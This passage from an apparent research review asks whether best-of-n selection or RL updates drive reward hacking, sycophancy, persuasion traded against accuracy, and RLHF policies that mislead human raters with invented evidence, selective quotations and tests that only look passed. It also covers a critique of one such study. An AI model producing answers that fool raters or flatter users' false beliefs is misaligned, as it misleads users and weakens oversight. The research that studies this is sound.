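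The same experiments include a stand-in for ideal RL, a version of best-of-n proposed by Khalaf and colleagues. For each question, it draws one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean μ. They show that when the reward is the answer's quantile, the output is almost identical to the exponential tilt, with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence at the same average reward. This version also showed the rise and fall, so ideal RL on quantiles would overoptimize much as selection does, although PPO is not guaranteed to behave like ideal RL.

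### A fall in correctness

All these experiments used another reward model as the gold judge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an answer key instead in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, selected one with an open reward model, and checked whether it was correct. They repeated the sampling three times. The questions came from GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

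| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | Accuracy at n = 512 with their correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers rose from 20.7% at the best n to 28.5% at n = 512. With two other reward models, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell as n increased. Best-of-512 has a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats from the base policy, and many RL policies exceed that.

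The correction, which Yu and colleagues call caution, lowers the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on answers from the starting policy. The network's prediction error is larger on answers unlike those, so they used it to measure how unusual an answer is and subtracted it from the answer's score. They say accuracy on GSM8K improves steadily with n after this correction, but their figures show it dropping slightly, from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1% at n = 512.

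On the two harder benchmarks, selecting the most ordinary answer without using the reward model worked better still, giving 11.9% on MATH-500 and 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard at n = 512. Some of this may reflect formatting. The GSM8K instructions asked for the final number in a set format, and Yu and colleagues point out that their correction favours answers that comply.

One example from Yu and colleagues resembles the answers that misled raters in the study by Wen and colleagues. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The solution that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 numbered its steps, defined its variables and explained each calculation, but it halved David's laundry instead of Sarah's and got a difference of 50 pounds instead of 100. A rater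 in a hurry could easily miss the mistake, but Yu and colleagues did not test this with human raters.

### How a good reward model can still select badly

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still choose badly at large n. Suppose it orders answers exactly as the gold judge would, except that it puts the worst 0.2% of answers at the top. It then disagrees with the gold judge on only about 0.4% of random pairs, which would be an excellent result on a held-out test. But best-of-64 returns one of these bad answers 12% of the time, and best-of-512 returns one 64% of the time.

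In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure the quality of a reward model by this kind of disagreement on pairs. They prove that if the disagreement is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the optimal win rate under the true reward. They note that large n can still lead selection to exploit the reward model. To choose n well, a developer needs some gold judgements of the selected answers, because held-out accuracy on ordinary pairs is not enough.

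### The same effect in robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection without a reward model learned from people. At each decision, a policy controlling a simulated robot arm proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best score for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, such as noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects. They could then rescore every chosen action with an accurate simulator.

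In one group of five tasks involving human safety, the robot finished safely in 82% of episodes with 30 candidates and 70% with 75, while safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, so the fall in safe completion is six episodes and could be chance. The researchers also picked this group because it showed the effect. Over all 60 task settings and three kinds of simulator error, safe completion rose from 43.8% without selection to 47.0% with 75 candidates. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8%. Selection with a faulty simulator therefore still helped on average, but only about half as much as with an accurate one.

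Khattar and colleagues provide firmer evidence from individual decisions. They saved all 75 candidates at each decision and applied a rule that considers only actions the faulty simulator predicts to be safe. The rule picked an action that was in fact unsafe in 95 decisions when it could choose from the first five candidates, and in 161 when it could choose from all 75. Both counts come from the same decisions and the same saved candidates, so the larger choice alone accounts for the increase. No filter based on the faulty simulator's predictions could have caught these actions.

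The robot results don't translate directly into values of n for text. The robot selects among 75 candidates every five control steps, up to 40 times in an episode. Each selection adds about 3.3 nats, so a full episode can reach about 130 nats, compared with about 3.3 for a single written answer chosen by best-of-75.

### Approval and truth

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that a reward model stands in for the human judge. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao et al. cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

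The riddle about holes and water shows how a gold reward model can miss such a failure. With 30,000 draws, the proxy selected an answer about potholes that let water in and damage passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than the 0.48 it had given the usual answer, a sponge. This appears as an improvement in the averaged curve. If people who compared answers for the gold model's training data tended to prefer invented statistics, the gold model will probably score answers with them higher too, and a policy that learns to invent them will appear to improve.

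None of these experiments measured both approval and correctness, so none yields a false positive rate. Gao et al., Coste et al. and Khalaf et al. measured simulated approval, and Yu et al. checked correctness. The GSM8K result from Yu et al. shows that heavy selection produces more wrong answers, but the false positive rate could still rise, fall or stay the same.

The rising part of these curves may also be a better place to look for misled raters than the falling part. A policy that misleads people has to produce wrong answers that they like more, and when the gold reward falls, the simulated raters like the answers less. On the rising part they like the answers more and more, and nobody records whether the answers are true. There, at equal proxy reward, best-of-n earned a higher gold reward than RL in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. If people respond as the gold model does, light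 best-of-n selection should win at least as much approval as light RL. But this is approval of all answers together, and the share that goes to wrong ones could still differ between the two methods.

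## Sycophancy and persuasion when nothing is trained

An answer can fool raters only where approval and truth differ, and experiments with a gold reward model do not record both. Research on sycophancy and persuasion studies cases where they can differ. Either a user states a false belief that the model can endorse or correct, or the model is asked to change someone's mind. Several groups have used best-of-n in these settings without updating any weights, so their results help show whether selection alone makes a model's answers more persuasive but less truthful.

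### Where reward models favour agreement

Selection can make sycophancy more common only if the reward model tends to score agreeing answers higher. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of such a tendency in human comparisons. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic helpfulness dataset on 23 features, such as which answer is more truthful or more polite. A simple statistical model using only these labels correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

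Selection enlarges even a small preference for agreement, such as six percentage points. Suppose an agreeing answer beats an otherwise similar one 56% of the time. Under the reward model's training formula, the agreeing answer then scores 0.24 points higher. If half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user, and the scores within each half are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, then about 60% of best-of-16 answers and about 64% of best-of-64 answers agree.

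*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the finding about human comparisons. It analyzes three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where the user was right.

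Shapira and colleagues measured how much finished reward models favor sycophantic answers. They used prompts, mostly from Sharma and colleagues' evaluation set, in which the user either hints at an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's previous answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). The questions came from the trivia sets TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and from AQuA, a set of algebra problems. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with three open reward models of 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

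The average agreeing answer scored higher than the average correcting one on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer, and it hardly varied with the size of the reward model.

That figure may be too high. An answer written under an instruction to support the user probably also sounds warmer and hedges less, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the *correct* answer. If those prompts were counted, some of the 30–40% is agreement with a correct answer rather than sycophancy.

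### Wrong answers polished by selection

Sharma and colleagues also used best-of-n to make answers as convincing as possible, then showed them to people. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "heat and temperature are the same thing" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space", and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by how probable Claude 2 rated each one. For each misconception, they instructed a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness to agree with it, drew 4,096 answers, and kept the one its reward model scored highest.

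The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these sycophantic answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowd workers without internet access also judged each pair. They too tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

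So best-of-n can return wrong answers that some people choose over right ones. We can't tell from this experiment how much selection contributed, because the workers never saw an unselected sycophantic answer, or one from an RL policy. The workers also judged other people's misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, since they may share the mistaken belief. If that is right, this experiment understates the problem for products that collect ratings from their own users.

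### Selection follows the reward model's lean

To test their theorem about best-of-n, Shapira and colleagues split their prompts into those where agreeing answers scored higher on average and those where correcting answers did. They then ran best-of-n on both groups with a different starting policy, an open Llama 3 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. As n grew, sycophancy rose in the group where the reward model favoured agreement and fell in the other.

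The average score gap therefore predicted the direction of the drift in both groups. This is a weaker test than it looks, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and then selected the answers. It does show that the reward model's lean carries over from one model's answers to another's, and that a gap measured on answers written to order predicts the direction of the drift in ordinary answers. The result applies only to whole groups of prompts and doesn't show that a larger gap on a given prompt produces a larger drift there.

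Other experiments changed the reward used for best-of-n selection without updating the policy. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Selecting with this modified version gave consistently less sycophantic answers than selecting with the original.

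Best-of-n sampling with a reward model that favours agreement on a minority of prompts can raise or lower overall sycophancy, depending on how often the starting policy agrees with the user. Suppose the reward model ranks every agreeing answer above every correcting answer on 35% of prompts, and does the reverse on the other 65%. If the starting policy agrees 20% of the time on every prompt, best-of-16 raises the overall rate to 34%. If it agrees 60% of the time on every prompt, best-of-16 lowers the rate to 35%.

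Shapira and colleagues also evaluated a policy that another team had trained with PPO from the same supervised Llama 3 model, and found it more sycophantic than that model. A shared starting policy is unusual in this literature and makes the comparison valuable, but the paper includes only one PPO checkpoint and doesn't report its KL divergence or average proxy reward. It also doesn't state that PPO optimized any of the three reward models used for selection. Because the paper reports the PPO policy's rate only for all the prompts together, it doesn't show whether training, like selection, shifted sycophancy on each group of prompts in the direction the reward model favored. It also doesn't show whether best-of-n at the same proxy reward would have accounted for all of the PPO policy's increase.

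### One reward model under selection and under RL

Sharma and colleagues came closer to the matched comparison by using the reward model behind Claude 2 for both best-of-n sampling and RL. The reward model had been trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. For best-of-n, they sampled 32 answers per prompt from the helpful-only Claude 1.3 and computed results for n = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. For RL, they measured sycophancy at points throughout the training of Claude 2. An appendix adds a second RL run, which optimized a 52-billion-parameter model against a different reward model.

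They tracked three behaviours. Feedback sycophancy is the change in a model's comments on an argument when the user claims to like or dislike it. Answer sycophancy is the loss of accuracy when the user hints at an answer. Mimicry sycophancy occurs when the user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet and the model repeats the error without correcting it.

| Behaviour | Best-of-n, up to n = 32 | RL on the same reward model | RL on another reward model |
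|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback sycophancy | no fall reported | rose | rose |
| Answer sycophancy | fell | no rise reported | rose |
| Mimicry sycophancy | fell | rose | no clear trend |

Best-of-n selection made mimicry less common, while RL with the same reward model made it more common. At face value, this is evidence that RL updates have an effect that selection doesn't. It is the most direct evidence of this from any study that measured sycophancy and used the same reward model for selection and RL.

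I would not put much weight on it, though, because the two arms differ in almost everything else.

 

Best-of-n selection started from a helpful-only Claude 1.3, while RL started from Claude 2's own supervised checkpoint. By the arithmetic above, the same reward model can reduce sycophancy in a policy that already repeats most wrong attributions and increase it in a less sycophantic one. The ordinary Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it, so the helpful-only version may well have been highly sycophantic from the start. Best-of-n also selected among answers to the test prompts themselves, while RL trained on a broad mix of prompts and affected answers about the poems only through the shared weights.

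The strength of optimization is also unknown for the RL policies. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from its starting policy, but Sharma and colleagues report neither the KL divergence nor the average proxy reward of the RL policies. They leave the interaction between reward model and optimization method to future work. The study lacks a best-of-n arm that samples from the supervised checkpoint where Claude 2's RL began and is plotted against the same scores.

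In another experiment, they applied much stronger selection, about 7.3 nats. They instructed the helpful-only model to be sycophantic about the 266 misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each, and selected with the Claude 2 reward model. This made the answers more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always ranks truthful answers first, about 25% were.

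An ideal judge returns a sycophantic answer only when the batch contains no truthful one. On about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, then, none of the 4,096 attempts contained a correction, so no selection method could have returned one. On roughly another half, the batch contained a correction, but the Claude 2 reward model ranked a sycophantic answer above it.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

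In all these experiments the reward model learned general preferences, and sycophancy was a side effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made persuasion itself the reward and measured the effect on people. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with a language model instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

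The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's belief would change. At every turn the system drew 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one with the largest predicted change. They tested this on two open Llama 3.1 models, 8B and 405B, which they had fine-tuned on ordinary dialogue. For comparison, they also trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

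| Change | Persuasion (percentage points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

A language model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset.

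Selection alone made the Llama models more persuasive to real people and less accurate. The smaller model's effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is good evidence that optimization pressure can trade accuracy for persuasiveness without RL updates.

Inaccurate claims alone do not explain the gain in persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, accurate or not, did predict it, at about 0.3 points of persuasion per claim. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate explains only about 0.35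 of the 2.32 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else the reward model selected for.

Selection did much less for models that developers had already trained heavily, raising the persuasiveness of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 by 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models give more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. If so, best-of-n results from an RL-trained policy are a poor guide to what best-of-n can do with the same policy before RL.

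The study has no RL arm. Imitation does update the weights, but it copies a fixed set of conversations and never searches for higher reward, so its failure to increase persuasion is weak evidence about RL. OpenAI's update of GPT-4o is suggestive. The updated model lost about 3.6 points of accuracy for each point of persuasion it gained, against about one point for selection on the Llama models. A difference like that in a matched experiment would favour the view that training adds something. But the models differ, and OpenAI has not disclosed what the update involved, so how much of it was RL is unknown.

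As with the robot arm, the nats add up over repeated selections. Each choice among 12 replies contributes up to 1.57 nats, so a conversation of seven turns, the average length, can reach about 11. Reaching that total with a single answer would take an n of about 160,000. An RL policy would have to be matched over whole conversations, because that is the level at which participants reported their beliefs.

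### A wrong adviser gains more than a right one

Political opinions have no answer key, so the persuasion experiments cannot yield a false positive rate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses questions with known answers. A judge has to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. In consultancy, one adviser who has read the story argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In debate, two advisers who have read it argue for opposite answers. The advisers can quote the story, and a tool marks which quotations are genuine.

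Khan and colleagues used best-of-n to make the advisers more persuasive. The adviser model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the reward model, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Like the judge, GPT-4-Turbo did not have the story, and it was not told which answer was right.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge too, a larger n made consultants win more often and made the judge less accurate. Those two facts determine what happened to the false positive rate. Let c be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes and w the share of wrong ones, which is the false positive rate. The consultants' win rate is (c + w)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2, so

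w = win rate − accuracy + ½.

If the win rate rises while accuracy falls, the false positive rate must rise by the size of the first change plus the size of the second. So selection alone made a judge believe more wrong answers, as the optimization-pressure explanation predicts. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already trained with RLHF argue well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

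The same model chose the arguments and judged them, so some of the rise may reflect quirks of GPT-4-Turbo that other judges don't share. Human judges saw only best-of-16 advisers. They were right 78% of the time with a consultant, against 60% with no help. By the formula, they believed correct consultants 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so they believed at most 44% of the wrong ones. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy with a consultant was only 54%, a gap of 8 points between right and wrong. No person judged an unselected consultant, so the experiment doesn't show whether selection misled people.

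Debate reversed the effect. Judges became more accurate as best-of-n made the debaters more persuasive, because the debater defending the correct answer gained more than its opponent. This also held with other language models as judges, and human judges reached 88% accuracy. The effect of optimization pressure on a judge therefore depends on whether an opponent can contest false claims. RLHF raters who see one answer at a time, like most users of chat products, are in the position of a judge with a single consultant.

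### Instructions that supply the behaviour

The clearest effects of selection in these studies came from models instructed to persuade or agree. Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to change the participant's mind, Khan and colleagues assigned each adviser an answer to defend, and Sharma and colleagues told their model to endorse the misconception. Such instructions make one-sided arguments common even before selection, so a batch of 12 or 16 samples nearly always contains several to choose from.

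The model is not told to defend option B in the journal question, so any persuasive defence of B has to arise unprompted. The experiments with instructions do not estimate how often that happens. In experiments without such instructions, such as the best-of-32 experiment with the Claude 2 reward model and the test with the supervised Llama 3 model, selection increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

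The instruction also changes the distribution from which KL divergence is measured. Best-of-16 from an instructed model is 1.84 nats from that model with its instructions, but it may be much further from the same model without them. If an RL policy learns to argue one-sidedly with no instruction, its KL divergence includes that whole distance. Matching it with best-of-n from an instructed model would attribute to selection a change that the prompt made.

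## What happened when people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues measured how often people approve wrong answers from a policy that was not instructed to persuade them. They used two tasks with known answers so they could check each rater's verdict.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct option for each question. Wen and colleagues kept that option and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

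Both starting policies had seven billion parameters. For question answering, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 examples of answers with arguments, and for programming they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 reference solutions. They then trained with PPO against three different proxy rewards:

- The task-specific reward model for question answering learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate experiments.
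- The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users pick the better of two models' answers to their own prompts.
- The programming reward was a check that gave 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting policy could pass.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they designed the programming check to resemble a rater. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The check's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters. The full set of tests, which determines whether a program counts as correct, had a correlation of 0.49 with the raters' verdicts.

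### The raters and their instructions

Thirty-five raters judged the question-answering arguments. They were native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten computer science and electronics students who knew Python judged the programs. The researchers had originally hired 45 people for question answering and 20 for programming, but dropped those who did badly in a training round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.

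Raters had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programs, they had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. They did not know which policy had produced an answer, and no rater judged the same question twice. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. They gave their confidence that the answer was correct in steps of 25 percentage points, and only a confidence above 50% counted as approval.

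For each task, the raters judged both policies on 250 questions. On 200 of these, the policies were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, so each false positive rate probably comes from about 100 questions. On the other 50, only one policy was right. Wen and colleagues reweighted the results to reflect how often each kind of question occurs.

### More approval for wrong answers

| Setting | False positive rate before and after RL | Raters' overall error rate before and after RL | Change in approval (points) |
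|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Question answering, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged the RL policy's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

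If the share of correct answers is constant, the extra approval can be divided between right and wrong answers. Half the sum of the changes in approval and in the raters' error rate is the change in the share of answers that are wrong but approved. Half the difference, approval minus error, is the change in the share that are right and approved. In programming, approved wrong programs rose by about 14 points as a share of all programs, and approved right ones did not change. With the general reward model, approved wrong answers rose by about 8 points and approved right ones by about 1. With the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved right ones fell by about 5, so training also made raters worse at recognizing right answers.

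The rises are too large to put down to chance. The smallest is 18 points, and with 100 questions per policy, each has a standard error of roughly 7 points. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual raters in the three settings, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049. Raters did not put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on question answering and spent slightly longer on the RL policy's programs than on the starting policy's.

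### What persuaded the raters

Besides inventing evidence, as in the journal question, the RL policy quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. In one story, the Belphins, who govern Earth, turn out to be robots. Both policies answered that they were an alien race and quoted the story. A rater noticed that the starting policy's quotation did not rule out robots. The RL policy argued that the Belphins came from another solar system, and the rater accepted its quotation as the evidence needed.

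On programming problems, the RL policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test. For one problem, the RL policy's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3%. But the starting policy's program had its faulty logic in a separate, clearly named function, where raters could easily find the mistake. The RL policy's program used nested loops with no such function, so raters relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

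The RL policy also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. In a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema-goers, the starting policy's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were two, which a rater spotted at once. The RL policy's program was also wrong, but it avoided this mistake and passed the five tests that the rater tried.

Best-of-n would probably reproduce some of these changes more easily than others. The reward depended directly on passing simple tests, so best-of-n would favour wrong programs that pass them. The reward did not measure readability, so best-of-n would return less readable programs only if they passed the tests more often.

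### Training on the truth

Wen and colleagues rewarded the control policy only for being correct, and raters judged its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the proxy rewards.

In question answering, the control stopped rewarding wrong answers, but it also stopped rewarding the argument, since only the choice of option counted. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure", which does not count as approval. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weak arguments rather than more honest ones. The programming control is easier to interpret because a program has no separate argument. Raters there became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

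### How much selection could have explained

The study has no best-of-n arm, so it cannot separate the effect of optimization pressure from an effect of the weight updates. It does report the starting policy's false positive rate, which readers can use to calculate how much selection would be needed.

Suppose that every answer to a question is wrong and raters approve 41.0% of them. If the reward model always ranks an answer they would approve above one they would reject, best-of-2 returns an approved answer 1 − 0.59², or 65.2%, of the time. The RL policy reached 65.1%. The same calculation gives 71.6% for the general reward model, where RL reached 70.2%, and 50.4% for programming, where RL reached 47.9%. Under these assumptions, two draws are enough to match each RL policy.

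Real selection would do worse because reward models predict approval imperfectly and because approval varies by question. If raters approve every wrong answer to 41% of the questions and none to the rest, selection cannot raise the approval rate at all. Still, the size of the rise doesn't suggest that only weight updates could produce it. Raters already often approved the starting policy's wrong answers, even though its fabricated evidence was weaker and its arguments less consistent. This somewhat favours the optimization-pressure explanation, but Wen and colleagues do not report how rare coherent defences of a wrong answer were before training.

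### Faults in the training setup

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the paper by Wen and colleagues in 2025. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), published on ICLR's blog track, re-examines that paper and argues that faults in the setup may explain much of the effect. A version on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, includes a reply from the original team.

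Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study. When they reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, the proxy reward again rose during training while correctness slipped. But their RL policies chose the same letter in about 98% of answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy released with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time. This led them to inspect the code, where they found problems in all three settings.

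| Setting | Problem with the reward | Problem with the policy's input or output |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | The reward model never saw the passage, either in its own training or during PPO | The policy saw only the start of the passage |
| Question answering, general reward model | The reward model did not see the passage during PPO | The policy saw only the start of the passage |
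| Programming | The check graded at most 384 tokens of output | The policy saw an incomplete problem description in about 30–35% of cases |

The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages were not enough. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge, since it chose the right option at least 92% of the time when given the full passage.

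A policy that can answer 13.6% of questions and must guess at the rest will be right about 57% of the time. According to the critics, the original policy went from about 52% correct to about 50%. The near-flat correctness in question answering is weak evidence that RLHF teaches persuasion instead of accuracy, because the policy had little room to become more accurate. Wen and colleagues report that correctness rose when they rewarded correct answers. If that control run used the same shortened passages, either the rise was small or the questions and options contained clues to the answer.

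The reward model also had no way to check quotations against the passage, because its input included only a question, two options and an argument. It could still reward an argument for sounding right. In programming, the limit on output length may also have made the RL policy's programs harder to read, because longer programs risked being cut off before they were complete, which could have encouraged dense ones.

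### The one setting that the critics corrected

Chandna and colleagues changed the setup and reran question answering with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read far longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before naming its answer, and rewrote the prompts to resemble those of Khan and colleagues, with a tool that marks whether each quotation comes from the passage.

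With these changes, the proxy reward and correctness rose together. The post reports that correctness rose from 49% to 72% in one place, and from 36% to 70% in another, where it describes the training curves. It does not explain the discrepancy, but the gain is large either way.

The critics then restored the old faults by shortening the passages and hiding them from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts. Correctness stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the missing text had prevented the policy from learning the task. However, in the original run the proxy reward had risen while correctness fell, and this did not happen again.

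This second result undercuts the claim in the post's summary that the missing information entirely explains the exploitation of the reward model, because the exploitation did not return when the critics removed that information again. The change of model or prompts must also matter, but the critics did not test these separately. The quotation tool could matter a good deal, since it exposes the kind of fabrication that had fooled raters.

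The test for exploitation is also narrow because it requires correctness to fall, and a policy that starts near chance has little room to fall. A policy could stay at 50% correctness and mislead raters more and more as its arguments improve, which is close to what Wen and colleagues found in their human study. The critics did not repeat that study, so nobody knows how raters would have judged the policies from either rerun.

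### What the two teams dispute

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They say this has happened in deployed products that optimized for user feedback, and could well happen again with future models. But they dispute that the experiment represents standard RLHF, and think its faults probably inflated the measured effects considerably. They did not rerun the task-specific setting, although they expect the same problems there. For programming, they checked the inputs and outputs but did not repeat the RL training. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect in that setting.

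The original researchers replied that they left the passage out deliberately. They argue that real raters cannot check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article simulates realistic supervision. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid them. They never instructed or trained the policy to deceive, and they maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

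The critics answer that the paper does not mention these choices. The original team cites earlier debate experiments as a precedent, but the critics point out that judges in those experiments had help that the reward model lacked, such as an opposing debater or verified quotations. An appendix to the original paper does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it, so few readers would have noticed the difference.

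The critics have the stronger argument about realism in question answering. A reward model may reasonably have less information than an expert, but a policy that usually cannot see the text it is asked about is a poor model of ordinary training. This criticism does not invalidate the human measurements, since the raters were blinded, had the full passage, and approved more wrong answers after training. These results show that RL against a reward that cannot check the facts can produce answers that fool people. The criticism weakens the programming result less because its reward needed no passage, although that reward was a deliberately weak check rather than a model trained on human preferences.

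The faults would also have affected a best-of-n arm in the original setup. It would have selected answers with the same blind reward model, so it too would have favoured arguments that sounded right. Any difference between the two methods would have applied only where the reward is nearly unrelated to the truth. The shift to a single letter would also have distorted a match on KL divergence. If a run that ended with 98% A began from the released starting policy, that shift alone accounts for about 2 nats, which multiplies the matching n by about seven.

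### Comparisons of preference

Other teams have asked people to judge both best-of-n and RL answers, but recorded only which answers people preferred. Nakano and colleagues reported preference rates for WebGPT which imply that, on the reward model's scale, best-of-64 improved on the starting policy by about 0.75 points and RL by about 0.32, but the two were not matched on proxy reward.

Nakano and colleagues suggest further reasons for the gap. RL requires tuning that best-of-n does not, and their RL runs may not have had the best settings. The starting policy mattered too. Carefully tuning its training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and RL. An experimenter who compares RL with a badly tuned starting policy could therefore credit the RL updates with gains that better sampling would also produce.

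They also found that their second reward model predicted human preferences well except for policies optimized with RL. This makes it a risky substitute for human judges in a matched comparison, because if it scores RL answers too highly but not best-of-n answers, the comparison will favour RL whichever answers people prefer.

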